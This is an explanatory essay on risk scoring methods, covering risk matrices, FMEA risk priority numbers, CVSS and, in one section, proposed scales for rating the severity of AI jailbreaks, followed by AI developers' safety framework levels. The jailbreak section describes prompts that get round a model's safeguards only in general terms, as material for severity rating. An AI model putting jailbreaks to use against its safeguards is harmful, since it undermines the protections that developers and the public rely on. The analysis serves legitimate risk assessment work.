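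Relabelling the categories in a lookup table does not change its ratings. A designer can call a category "Remote", 2 or 200, and the cell that combines it with Catastrophic is still rated Serious. The trade-off in that cell is somebody's judgement and may be a bad one, but a critic can find the cell and dispute it. In a formula, the numbers chosen as labels together determine the trade-off, and few users would think to look for a judgement there.

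In *Problems with Scoring Methods and Ordinal Scales in Risk Assessment* (2010), Hubbard and Evans argued that the benefit people see in scoring methods is probably illusory in most cases. Among other things, they objected to treating ordinal numbers as ratio quantities and ignoring correlations between risks. Hubbard's consultancy sells quantitative alternatives, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but that does not affect the relabelling problem.

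There is still a respectable case for crude sums. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that adding up a few relevant measurements with equal weights often predicted outcomes better than expert judges did. Nobody had derived the weights from theory, but Dawes could compare the predictions with outcomes, such as students' later grades. People could come to trust a risk score in the same way if enough of the events it ranks happened and someone recorded them.

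### When adding labels is valid

Sound engineers measure amplification in decibels. A gain of 10 decibels is a tenfold increase in power, and 20 decibels is a hundredfold increase. If a signal passes through a 20-decibel amplifier and then a 10-decibel one, the total gain is 30 decibels, a thousandfold increase. Adding the labels multiplies the increases in power because the decibel scale is logarithmic.

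Likelihood and severity scores can be meaningfully added if both are logarithms to the same base, as on a risk matrix with logarithmic axes. Their sum is then the logarithm of the expected loss, plus a constant.

Suppose likelihood label 1 means a probability of one in 100,000 and each further step is ten times as likely, while severity label 1 means a loss of $1,000 and each further step is ten times as costly. A hazard with likelihood 1 and severity 5 then has an expected loss of $100, and one with likelihood 2 and severity 3 has an expected loss of $10. Adding the labels gives scores of 6 and 5, which rank the hazards correctly, and the one-point difference corresponds to the tenfold difference in expected loss. Multiplying the labels gives 5 and 6, which reverses the ranking.

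Designers who claim this exception have to show that each label represents a real quantity and that every step on the scale multiplies that quantity by the same factor. The probability bands in the 1993 military standard would fail this test because their widths are unequal.

The factor must also be the same on both axes. Suppose each likelihood step is still tenfold but each severity step only triples the loss. The hazard with likelihood 2 and severity 3 is then 10 times as likely as the one with likelihood 1 and severity 5, and one-ninth as severe. Its expected loss is about 11% higher, yet its scores add up to 5 rather than 6. A designer could correct for this by giving each likelihood step about 2.1 times the weight of a severity step, but only after working out both factors.

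The risk itself must be the product of the factors on the axes, with each factor counted once. If two axes both reflect how much skill an attacker needs, adding their scores counts skill twice.

Zero has no logarithm, so a label of 0 on a logarithmic scale marks a reference amount of a factor, not its absence. If a factor can be absent, and its absence would eliminate the risk whatever the other factors are, the designers need a rule outside the sum for that case.

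A scheme that passes all these tests still gives approximate answers, because each label covers a range of values. If each band spans a factor of ten, two risks in the same cell can differ by up to a factor of 100 on a two-axis grid, and by up to a factor of 10,000 with four axes.

### The risk priority number

In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways in which each part or production step could fail and decide which failures to work on first. Car makers and their suppliers traditionally gave each failure three ratings from 1 to 10: severity, occurrence (how often the cause arises) and detection. The detection scale runs backwards, so that 10 means the existing checks are very unlikely to catch the problem. The risk priority number is the product:

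risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Multiplying the ratings would make sense if they were real quantities, such as a loss in dollars, a frequency, and the probability that the checks miss the fault. Their product would then be the expected loss from faults that get through. MIL-STD-1629A, the US military's 1980 procedure for the same kind of analysis, includes an estimate of the expected number of losses. It multiplies a part's failure rate, its operating time, the share of failures that take a particular form, and the probability that such a failure causes the loss in question.

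The car industry's ratings are not such quantities. In the 2008 manual of the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American trade body, an occurrence rating of 5 on a production line corresponds to about one failure in 2,000, and a rating of 10 to at least one in ten. Raising the rating from 5 to 10 therefore doubles the risk priority number, although failures become at least 200 times as frequent. Neighbouring ratings differ by factors of between 2 and 10, so the occurrence scale is roughly logarithmic. If the other two scales were too, adding the ratings would be more accurate than multiplying them.

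John Bowles set out the main objections in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* (2003). The ratings are ordinal, so their product has no clear meaning. The products run from 1 to 1,000 but take only 120 different values, with wide gaps near the top, such as the one between 900 and 1,000. Many very different failures tie. Twenty-four combinations of ratings give exactly 120, including a failure with severity 10 that checks will probably catch (10 × 6 × 2) and one with severity 2 that they will almost certainly miss (2 × 6 × 10). A one-point disagreement about one rating changes the product by 81 if the other two ratings are both 9, but by only 4 if they are both 2.

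Many companies required action on every failure whose ratings multiplied to more than a fixed limit, often 100. This gave engineers a reason to lower a rating by a point to bring the product under the limit. AIAG's 2008 manual advised against such thresholds, using an example of two failures. One had ratings of 9, 2 and 5, for a product of 90, and the other had 7, 4 and 4, for a product of 112. The manual recommended working on the first, because its severity rating was 9, compared with 7 for the second.

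In 2019 AIAG and the VDA, the German car industry's association, published a joint *FMEA Handbook* that replaced the risk priority number with an action priority of High, Medium or Low. Engineers still rate severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, but they look up the combination in a table instead of multiplying the ratings. The table gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. For a High, the team must find a way to improve the controls or write down why the existing ones are good enough. The team should do the same for a Medium and may do so for a Low.

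| Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number | Action priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 | High |
| 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 | Medium |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 112 | Medium |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 300 | Medium |

The table gives the same priorities if the ratings are relabelled with different numbers in the same order, and a rare but deadly failure no longer ranks below a common nuisance. It is also coarser, since three levels now cover all 1,000 combinations. The two failures that AIAG used in the 2008 manual to warn against thresholds now get the same level, so the handbook no longer settles the choice between them. The handbook also states that the levels rank the need for action and not the size of the risk, which is a more modest claim and easier to defend.

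### The Common Vulnerability Scoring System

Software companies and security teams rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains it. An analyst answers multiple-choice questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker needs physical access, and the system converts the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 9 to 10 are Critical, 7 to 8.9 High, 4 to 6.9 Medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 Low.

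Version 3.1, from 2019, calculated the main score with a formula. Each answer had a number. For the route of attack, for example, the network counted 0.85 and physical access 0.2. In the simpler case, where the damage stays within the component that has the flaw, the steps were:

exploitability = 8.22 × route × complexity × privileges needed × user interaction

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

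score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 if the loss is high, 0.22 if it is low and 0 if there is none. If all three are zero, the whole score is zero.

A flaw with the highest possible ratings for ease of exploitation and impact gets 3.89 for exploitability and 5.87 for impact, for an overall score of 9.8. If every exploitability answer changes to the most difficult option, exploitability falls to 0.12, about 1/32 of its earlier value, but the overall score falls only to 6.0 because the formula adds the two parts. That is still higher than the 5.3 for a flaw that anyone can exploit over the network but that leaks only a little information.

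The formula multiplies the numbers assigned to the answers, as if they were probabilities, to get exploitability. It then adds exploitability to impact, which would be right if both were logarithms. It is hard to find a single interpretation of the numbers that justifies both steps.

FIRST's working group based the numbers on judgement, not on measurements of attacks. It sorted real flaws into severity groups and then, with the accountancy firm Deloitte & Touche, adjusted the formula until its scores matched the groups. In *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), Spring, Hatleback and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University objected that the designers had turned ordinal answers into numbers and done arithmetic on them without adequate justification. They also complained that organisations used the scores as measures of risk, although the system rates the technical severity of a flaw. FIRST's own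 user guide for version 3.1 makes the second point too.

Allodi and Massacci, in *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014), compared scores from the older version 2 with records of which flaws attackers had exploited. They found that fixing a flaw just because it had a high score was no better than choosing flaws at random, while the presence of an exploit on criminal markets was a much better guide. This counts against the common practice of using the scores to decide which flaws to fix, more than against the formula itself, since attackers may not exploit a flaw even if it is severe.

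Version 4, released in November 2023, dropped the formula. Its designers sorted about 15 million possible sets of answers into 270 groups of roughly similar severity. They asked experts to compare flaws representing the groups, used the comparisons to rank the groups, and asked experts where to set the boundaries between Low, Medium, High and Critical. They then spread the groups in each level across that level's range of scores. Within each group, a small adjustment changes the score when an answer changes. The designers intended this change to be smaller than the uncertainty in the experts' ranking.

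The order of the 270 groups therefore comes from direct judgements about whole flaws, not from a number such as 0.85. The spacing of the scores is still a convention. Critical groups are all scored between 9 and 10, while Low groups are spread over almost four points. A score of 8 therefore does not mean that a flaw is twice as severe as one that scores 4, and an average of scores depends on the same arbitrary spacing.

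### Two scales for jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an unusual way of prompting an AI model that gets round its safeguards. Some jailbreaks produce mildly undesirable answers, while others make a model useful for serious attacks on computer systems. In July 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published an early draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, a scale for rating jailbreaks, so that companies and governments could discuss them in the same terms. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the proposal as explicitly modelled on the software scoring system, and names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies helping to draft it.

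In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of a similar Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and will test the framework on different jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

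Both scales have four components, and both add up points.

| Question | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Capability gain, up to 4 points | Capability gain, 0 to 3 points |
| How many kinds of task does it work on? | Breadth; 0 if it works on only one vulnerability | Capability scope, 0 to 3; full points for at least two unrelated kinds |
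| How easy is it to use? | Ease of weaponization; more points if the user needs less skill and effort | Ease of deployment, 0 to 3; full points if a novice can use it with little effort |
| How easy is it to obtain? | Discoverability; 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Ease of discovery, 0 to 3; full points if anyone can look it up |

Anthropic considers expertise in computer security under capability gain and skill with language models under ease of weaponization, to keep the components distinct. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because an attacker who needs an expert to pick out the working answers has gained less.

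The sum of the four scores gives an initial level from CJS-0 (Informational) to CJS-4 (Critical), which assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it if a jailbreak reveals a serious new flaw in widely used software, if the developer can't fix it soon, or if it becomes more dangerous when combined with other known jailbreaks. Because levels can only be raised, a dangerous jailbreak is less likely to end up with a low one, but levels will drift upwards wherever assessors are cautious. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as CJS-4, and an example that any common tutorial contains as CJS-0.

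The Forum groups its components into severity and likelihood, and adds the two to reach a rating from low to critical. Tom's Hardware explains that capability gain also acts as both a floor and a ceiling, so a jailbreak that offers nothing an attacker couldn't get elsewhere matters little on this scale, however easy it is to find and use. Anthropic instead stops scoring if the capability gain is zero and assigns CJS-0.

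Anthropic's stopping rule handles a case that a sum of logarithms would get wrong. A technique that gains an attacker nothing adds no risk, however many people know it, but a plain sum would still include points for breadth and ease. A zero for breadth doesn't need such a rule, because a jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability can still do harm.

Both scales measure gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have helped an attacker a great deal. The same behaviour today gets CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw. A lower level for an old jailbreak may mean that other tools have caught up rather than that the developer has improved its safeguards.

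On the Forum's capability scale, a jailbreak gets 0 if the model offers no gain over existing tools, and 3, the top score, if the model performs about as well as it would with no safeguards. That performance could be a large gain for a powerful model. A jailbreak of a weak model might fit both descriptions, so assessors have to compare the model with existing tools first.

### Scoring an invented case

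Suppose a tester with privileged access finds a jailbreak and reports it privately. The jailbreak makes a model as capable as it would be without safeguards, but only on a few closely related tasks, and a fairly experienced user has to step in several times to keep it working. On the Forum's scale, reasonable scores would be 3 for capability gain, 1 for scope, 1 for ease of deployment and 0 for ease of discovery. The first two add up to 4 for severity and the last two to 1 for likelihood, for a total of 5 out of 12.

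Anthropic's draft would give the same jailbreak 4 for capability gain if its output matched that of a security expert and misuse would have severe consequences. The jailbreak would get 0 for discoverability as long as the tester kept it confidential. The sum of the scores would set the initial level, which assessors could raise if, for example, the model had already found a dangerous new flaw in common software.

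A jailbreak that offers a small gain, 1 on the Forum's scale, and scores 2 on everything else would total 7 and rank above the tester's. If the Forum had numbered its categories 0, 1, 3 and 9 instead of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the tester's jailbreak would rank higher, with 11 to the other's 10. Both numberings keep the categories in the same order, so that order alone can't determine which jailbreak is worse.

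A floor and a ceiling on the rating can settle the ranking without arithmetic. If a capability gain of 3 guaranteed at least a High rating and a gain of 1 allowed at most a Medium, the tester's jailbreak would rank higher whatever the points added up to. These limits use only the order of the categories, so renumbering the categories in the same order doesn't change the result. They also make explicit the judgement that capability matters most, so critics of the draft can dispute it.

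### How logarithmic the jailbreak scales are

Anthropic claims something like the logarithm exception. It calls its scale "logarithmic in spirit" and intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. This is sensible because the harm from a jailbreak plausibly grows with the help it gives each attacker, the number of tasks it covers and the number of people who can obtain and use it. If these factors multiply, adding their logarithms is the right way to combine them.

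But "several times" is not a fixed factor, and for adding the scores to make sense, a point for breadth would have to multiply the harm by as much as a point for discoverability does. Breadth is the easiest component to check, because an assessor can count tasks. Ease of use could be measured in hours of work, and discoverability by the cost of finding the technique. Capability gain is harder to quantify, although the time a jailbreak saves an expert might serve as a measure.

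The factors may not simply multiply, either. Anthropic notes that when an attack needs several steps, a broader jailbreak is more likely to cover all of them. Increasing coverage from three of four necessary steps to all four could then matter far more than increasing it from one to two, even though the proportional increase is smaller.

Even if every point on each of the Forum's four components tripled the harm, each score would still cover a threefold range, so two jailbreaks with the same total could differ in harm by almost a factor of 81. Two totals would have to differ by at least four points for the higher one to guarantee greater harm, and even then only if the top category on each component has an upper limit. The totals of 5 and 7 would be too close to show which of those two jailbreaks is worse.

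The developers could test the order of the totals more easily than the logarithms. They could ask security experts to compare pairs of whole jailbreaks, as the designers of CVSS version 4 did with software flaws, and see how often the totals agree with the experts. Good agreement would support using the totals to decide which jailbreak to fix first. It would not show that one level is several times as serious as another, because pairwise comparisons only give an order.

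## How people assign and read the ratings

One person chooses the ratings that a grid or formula combines, and someone else usually acts on the result. Researchers have studied both steps, though far less than the mathematics. Some have examined written ratings and rules from companies and hospitals, and others have asked volunteers to read matrices in controlled experiments.

### Thirty papers from the oil industry

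Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014), in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, reviewed how petroleum engineers use risk matrices. JPT's remark about illogical colouring came from a summary of their work. They searched an industry database for "risk matrix" and "risk matrices" and found 527 papers. They dropped 120 from before 2000, kept the 68 that both recommended matrices as best practice and demonstrated one, and then removed papers that repeated the same example. The remaining 30 papers therefore contain examples that supporters of risk matrices chose to publish.

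All 30 papers in the review broke at least one of Cox's colouring conditions. That is not necessarily a serious flaw, because the conditions are so strict that meeting them can turn a rare catastrophe green. More worryingly, eight of the papers used a matrix in which a yellow hazard could have a larger expected loss than a red one. In the reviewers' example, a 5% chance of losing $250 million (an expected loss of $12.5 million) is yellow, while a 25% chance of losing $3 million (an expected loss of $750,000) is red.

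In 25 of the 30 papers, a higher category number meant a worse rating, and in the other five a lower number did. Thomas and colleagues took a published drilling example with six categories on each axis, multiplied the ratings, and ranked three possible accidents once with each numbering.

| Accident | Chance | Cost | If 6 is worst | If 1 is worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $1–5 million | 5 × 4 = 20, ranked first | 2 × 3 = 6, ranked second |
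| Well-control problem | 10% | $5–20 million | 3 × 5 = 15, ranked second | 4 × 2 = 8, ranked third |
| Blowout | 5% | Over $20 million | 2 × 6 = 12, ranked third | 5 × 1 = 5, ranked first |

This is the relabelling problem again, caused by multiplying the ratings. If the engineers had added them, the loss of fluid would have come first in both directions. Elsewhere in their analysis, the reviewers assumed costs of $3 million, $12.5 million and $50 million. With those costs, the expected losses are $1.2 million, $1.25 million and $2.5 million, so the more popular direction ranks the three accidents in reverse order of expected loss, although the two smaller losses are nearly tied.

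### Ratings that cluster

Six of the 30 papers gave ratings for more than 15 hazards each. In these, 83% of the likelihood ratings and 52% of the severity ratings were "centred", meaning neither the lowest nor the highest on the scale. Thomas and colleagues saw this as a sign of centring bias, the tendency to avoid extreme answers. But an even spread over a five-point scale would put 60% of ratings in the middle three levels, which is well below the likelihood figure and above the severity figure.

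Siefert and Smith (2010), in *Cognitive Biases in the Risk Matrix*, analysed 1,412 original risk entries from two industrial programmes that used a 5×5 matrix.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entries with this likelihood | 58 | 272 | 754 | 288 | 40 |
| Entries with this severity | 20 | 145 | 538 | 599 | 110 |

More than half of the entries had a likelihood of 3. Half of the severity ratings were 4 or 5, and only 12% were 1 or 2. Likelihood rose slightly with severity (correlation 0.22). Siefert and Smith called this diagonal bias, and suggested that engineers first place their risks far from the safe corner of the matrix because they expect to move them towards it later.

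They explained the clustering partly by prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles, which holds that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. This explanation is somewhat weak, because the weight someone gives to a known probability is not an estimate of an unknown one. Their other, simpler explanation is that people take cues from the answers on offer. A respondent may tick the third box for weekly television viewing whether it reads "9–12 hours" or "5–6 hours".

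Nobody knew the true likelihood and severity of these risks, so the data can't show how many of the ratings were wrong. Engineers may not record trivial risks, and they may stop calling a problem a risk once it is nearly certain. Either habit would reduce the number of ratings at the ends of the scales, even if the ratings themselves were unbiased.

Clustering makes the matrix less useful for telling hazards apart. Two of these entries picked at random would have the same likelihood rating 37% of the time, compared with 20% if the ratings were evenly spread.

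### Raters who disagree

Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, studied ratings of hazards in public leisure activities, including travel. They found that different assessors may give the same hazard vastly different ratings, and that the ratings still varied widely after lengthy reflection and learning. They attributed the differences to worldviews, beliefs and social factors that assessors seldom acknowledge. For example, two people who agree on how often children fall out of trees may disagree on whether a broken arm is a serious harm or an ordinary part of growing up.

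If that is the main cause, more training will not make the ratings more consistent. But leisure may be unusually hard to rate, because people disagree about how much risk it should involve. Engineers rating a hydraulic hose, for example, might differ less.

Some disagreement comes from the category names. In one of the petroleum papers, "frequent" meant more than once a year, and in another it meant more than once in ten years. The second paper also described "frequent" as happening several times a year at the same location, so an accident that happens every five years fits its numerical definition but not its verbal one.

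People can interpret a probability word differently even when it has been defined with a number. Thomas and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Budescu and others in which participants received guidelines defining "very likely" as a probability above 90%, but still gave the phrase probabilities from 43% to 99%. In *Quantifying intra organisational risks* (2014), Anderson and colleagues studied power-station engineers and a comparison group of students with work experience, and found that the choice of words on the scale changed the probabilities people gave.

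In *A Review of Risk Matrices Used in Acute Hospitals in England*, Kaya, Ward and Clarkson (2019) analysed hospitals' written policies and procedures. They found many different matrices, some with designs that could make staff more likely to rank hazards in the wrong order, and concluded that hospitals may give too little guidance on using them. *Evaluation of the formal risk assessment practice in hospitals in England*, an analysis of policies from one hundred hospitals, reports that the hospitals often defined a risk as an undesired event. Under that definition, a patient's fall is itself the risk, however likely it is.

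*Trust-level risk evaluation and risk control guidance in the NHS East*, by Card, Ward and Clarkson, examines the hospital, mental health and ambulance organisations of one English region. All of them relied exclusively on matrices to evaluate risks, and their guidance was especially weak on how to score likelihood. All three hospital studies are based on documents, so they are evidence of the instructions staff received, not of the ratings they gave.

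### One pond, five likelihoods

Raters can also disagree because they are answering different questions. Suppose a council is rating a fenced pond in a public park, and the raters agree on the facts. In any year there is a 10% chance that someone falls in and needs minor treatment, and a 0.1% chance that someone drowns. Without the fence, the chances would be 20% and 0.5%. The council uses the five likelihood bands of the UK's National Risk Register: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%.

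| What the rater has in mind | Over one year | Over 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical accident, with the fence | 10%, band 4 | 88%, band 5 |
| Typical accident, without the fence | 20%, band 4 | 99%, band 5 |
| Drowning, with the fence | 0.1%, band 1 | 2%, band 3 |
| Drowning, without the fence | 0.5%, band 2 | 10%, band 4 |

Raters can put the same pond in any of the five likelihood bands, and call its severity minor or catastrophic, without making a mistake. The ratings depend on whether they rate the typical case or the worst one, whether they count the existing controls, and how long a period they consider. If the council owns forty such ponds, raters also have to choose whether to rate one pond or all of them together. The chance of a drowning in at least one of the forty this year is about 4%, which is band 3.

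A form can specify what to rate in a line or two, for example the chance of a death at this pond in the next twelve months with the present fence. If it doesn't, raters can choose whichever question suits them. *Risk matrices* (Pickering, 2010) lists justifying a proposal among the common uses of a matrix. A parks manager who wants money to replace the fence could rate the chance of a drowning over 20 years as if there were no fence, and get a catastrophe in band 4 using only true numbers.

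### Reading the grid

Even when the ratings are good, readers have to understand them. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues found almost no earlier experiments on this, so they ran two at Cambridge, both about imaginary floods (*How People Understand Risk Matrices*, 2021).

The first had 1,426 participants, representative of the UK population by age and sex. The researchers randomly gave each person one of four formats: an ordinary matrix with rectangular cells, one with square cells, one whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner, or a short paragraph. The likelihood bands were the same as those used for the pond, with each step roughly a fivefold increase.

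Eight easy questions tested whether people could read the format, for instance by asking for the likelihood of risk A. People with the ordinary matrix got 6.8 of these right on average. Another 18 questions involved comparing risks, and many participants struggled with them. One asked which of two risks had the larger reduction in likelihood. If the likelihood of one flood falls from 30% to 10% and that of another falls from 0.5% to 0.1%, each moves down one cell, but the first reduction is 20 percentage points and the second is 0.4.

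People answered an average of 7.6 of the 18 comparisons correctly with the ordinary matrix and 7.2 with plain text, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only the matrix with growing cells did significantly better than text, though its average was only 7.75. Sutherland and Protopopescu's leaflet about the research, *Which risk should I fix?*, gives the result for the ordinary matrix as 7 of 18.

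The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the labels. Half of the people saw categories numbered 1 to 5, and the other half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times as great as the one before. They also tested whether it helped to put the explanations of the categories on the axes instead of in a separate key. These are the average scores out of 18:

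| Format | Labels 1 to 5 | Labels 1 to 625 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary matrix, separate key | 7.60 | 10.32 |
| Ordinary matrix, explanations on the axes | 7.84 | 10.86 |
| Growing cells, separate key | 7.40 | 10.10 |
| Growing cells, explanations on the axes | 8.36 | 11.05 |
| Text, separate key | 7.23 | 10.91 |
| Text, explanations in the text | 7.09 | 9.19 |

The new labels raised the average from 7.6 to 10.4, by far the largest effect in either experiment. Part of the gain was almost automatic, because some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, and the labels gave the answer. But most of the effect remained when the researchers excluded those questions. Growing cells were not significantly better than ordinary ones, and moving the explanations made no clear difference overall.

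The leaflet reports a result of 11 out of 18 for the redesigned matrix, which has all three changes. An ordinary matrix with the new labels and the explanations on its axes did almost as well, and so did a paragraph of text with the new labels and a separate key. Most of the improvement therefore came from the numbers, and very little from the grid.

The likelihood labels describe real bands, but the impact scale in the UK register is ordinal, and nobody has shown that each level is five times as bad as the one below. Labelling the impact levels from 1 to 625 would therefore give readers an invented ratio. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that such numbers could make an assessment look more precise than it is, though they think vague words are a greater danger.

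The participants were members of the public, and fewer than a third of those in the second experiment were used to risk matrices. Those who were used to them did comparatively well with the ordinary design, perhaps because they had practised on it. Professional training doesn't prevent every misreading, though. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary scales, but only 56% did when both scales were logarithmic.

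Both experiments also asked people whether a council should make a flood less likely or less harmful, when the two options cost the same and each moved the flood by one cell. If every step on both axes is fivefold, the two options reduce the expected loss about equally. People slightly preferred to reduce the harm, whichever format they saw.

### Crossing a colour boundary

The Cambridge group used matrices without coloured cells in these experiments and studied colour separately. Sutherland and Protopopescu report that people's decisions were biased towards moving a risk from one colour to another, which the researchers call the boundary-crossing effect. Highly numerate people were the most likely to show it.

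On the military grid, this bias could lead a programme to choose a much less valuable repair. Suppose the programme can afford only one of two repairs, and the probability bands are those of the 1993 standard. The first repair cuts the chance of a $10 million loss from 20% to 5%. This lowers the expected loss by $1.5 million, but the hazard stays High because it only moves from Frequent to Probable. The second cuts the chance of a $5 million loss from 0.15% to 0.05%. This lowers the expected loss by only $5,000, but the hazard drops from Serious to Medium. A manager who wants to see a cell change colour will choose the second repair, even though it reduces the expected loss by one three-hundredth as much.

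A manager may have a good reason to rate a risk Medium, since a Medium risk doesn't need the users' formal agreement. In that case the incentive comes from the approval rules, and even an unbiased manager would respond to it.

Numerate people were more prone to the effect, even though they are better equipped to work out the expected losses. This suggests that being good with numbers in general does not prevent the effect. It is also a concern for organisations because, as Sutherland and Protopopescu point out, numerate people are the most likely to use matrices at work.

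The leaflet advises against colour when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them. In a research paper quoted in the blog post *Color and Risk Evaluation*, Proto, Recchia and colleagues suggest that colour might be useful if an organisation wants to push people towards particular actions, for example when a colour marks the level at which they must act. They consider their advice especially relevant where the colours have no clear numerical cut-offs, and where the users are numerate but untrained in matrices.

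### The case for a shared grid

When Bratvold presented the petroleum review at a conference in 2013, some practitioners in the audience objected that matrices were good communication tools despite their flaws. According to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, he replied that "using risk matrices mean we are having the wrong conversation", and asked why the goal should be to keep risk management simple.

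In the oil and gas industry, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology, the operating company, its contractors and other partners usually meet to list possible accidents and rate them in a risk matrix. If the drilling engineer rates the likelihood of a blowout as 2 and the contractor rates it as 4, they learn that they disagree, and one of them may know something the other doesn't. Without the matrix, both might have said "unlikely" and moved on. A written rating also gives outsiders something definite to challenge later.

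Even critics of risk matrices accept that they have some uses. Thomas and colleagues concede that a matrix may be better than doing nothing, since any approach that gets people to discuss the risks will help. Siefert and Smith call matrices a subjective but useful way to check that each risk has received attention. Talbot adds that a matrix can be cost-effective when time or money is short or the risk is simple, such as lifting heavy objects at work.

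The benefit of discussing ratings depends on how people run the meeting. *A framework to support risk assessment in hospitals* (Kaya, Ward and Clarkson, 2018) lists a lack of consistency, transparency and wide consultation among the problems with hospital practice. A person who fills in a matrix alone has no discussion at all. If a group starts with ratings of 2 and 4, agrees on 3 and records only the 3, readers can't see the disagreement, and there is one more rating in the middle of the scale. The group could avoid this by writing down ratings before the discussion and keeping the reasons afterwards.

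The engineer and the contractor could also start such a conversation without a matrix. If each wrote down a percentage, they would see how far apart they were.

### Do matrices improve decisions?

In 2014, Thomas and colleagues knew of no published scientific study showing that matrices improve risk-management decisions. The Cambridge experiments have since compared matrices with text, and the matrices did slightly better, but the experiments tested understanding and simple choices, not decisions at work. Each matrix showed only one or two risks, which may understate the value of a grid, since a paragraph describing twenty hazards would be much harder to read.

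The evidence from hospitals is indirect because it concerns risk assessment tools in general. Card and colleagues wrote that these tools had made healthcare organisations better at identifying hazards but had not led to measurable improvements in patient safety. They suspected that this was partly because staff had almost no useful guidance on how to control a hazard once they had found it, a problem that even a perfect ranking of hazards would not have fixed.

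Talbot admits that there is little research on the benefits he claims, such as better discussion. He notes that many successful organisations use matrices, but he found no evidence linking their use to long-term survival. Successful organisations do many things, so their use of matrices is weak evidence that matrices help.

In a direct test, researchers would give several teams the same list of hazards and the same budget. Some teams would use a matrix, others would estimate probabilities and losses, and the rest would only discuss the hazards. The researchers would need hazards with known frequencies, such as the infections in the blood transfusion study, so that they could calculate the expected harm that remained after each team spent its budget.

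## How AI safety frameworks define their levels

AI developers' safety frameworks are published policies that state which risks a company tracks and what it will do about them. Most of the disasters they cover, such as an epidemic that someone starts with a model's help, have never happened, so developers cannot rate the risk by counting past cases, as a hospital can with falls. Most developers instead base their levels on what a model can do.

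### Capability, risk and safeguards

A level in a safety framework may refer to capability, risk or safeguards. A very capable model can carry little risk if safeguards restrict its use.

Suppose two companies run identical copies of a model that could teach a novice to make a chemical weapon. One company lets 20 employees use it on an isolated computer, and the other sells access to 100 million people. If one person in ten million would attempt an attack, the second company has about ten such customers, while the first almost certainly has no such employee. Both copies have the same capability level, which gives both companies reason to think about access and safeguards but doesn't measure how likely an attack is.

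### Anthropic's levels

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs) modeled on biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models that showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but offered little that a search engine couldn't. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that had limited ability to act on their own. Anthropic left the definition of ASL-4 for later.

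Anthropic originally used the same AI Safety Level (ASL) number to label both a model and the precautions around it. A company that had "reached ASL-3" could therefore have built a dangerous model or put strong security in place. In October 2024 Anthropic separated the two meanings, using capability thresholds to describe models and ASL standards to describe the safeguards a model needs once it crosses a threshold.

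Version 3 of the policy, in force since February 2026, keeps capability thresholds but relies less on fixed levels. It separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduces Risk Reports, in which the company must argue how much risk remains, given a model's capabilities and safeguards. A Risk Report is therefore closer to a risk assessment than an ASL number was.

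Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help more capable groups, such as expert teams with moderate resources, to produce novel weapons whose damage could far exceed that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The thresholds differ in both the weapon and who receives the help, although they are numbered as if they were on a single scale. In principle, a model could help experts design a novel weapon but be poor at teaching beginners to make a known one.

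### From four levels to two at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was the company's first published process for tracking catastrophic risks from its models. It had four levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical), which OpenAI assigned before and after safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk".

In April 2025 OpenAI published a second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has only two levels, High and Critical, and calls them capability thresholds. OpenAI removed Low and Medium because they had no operational role. Each remaining level comes with specific commitments, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under the new rules, OpenAI can release a High model if its safeguards are good enough.

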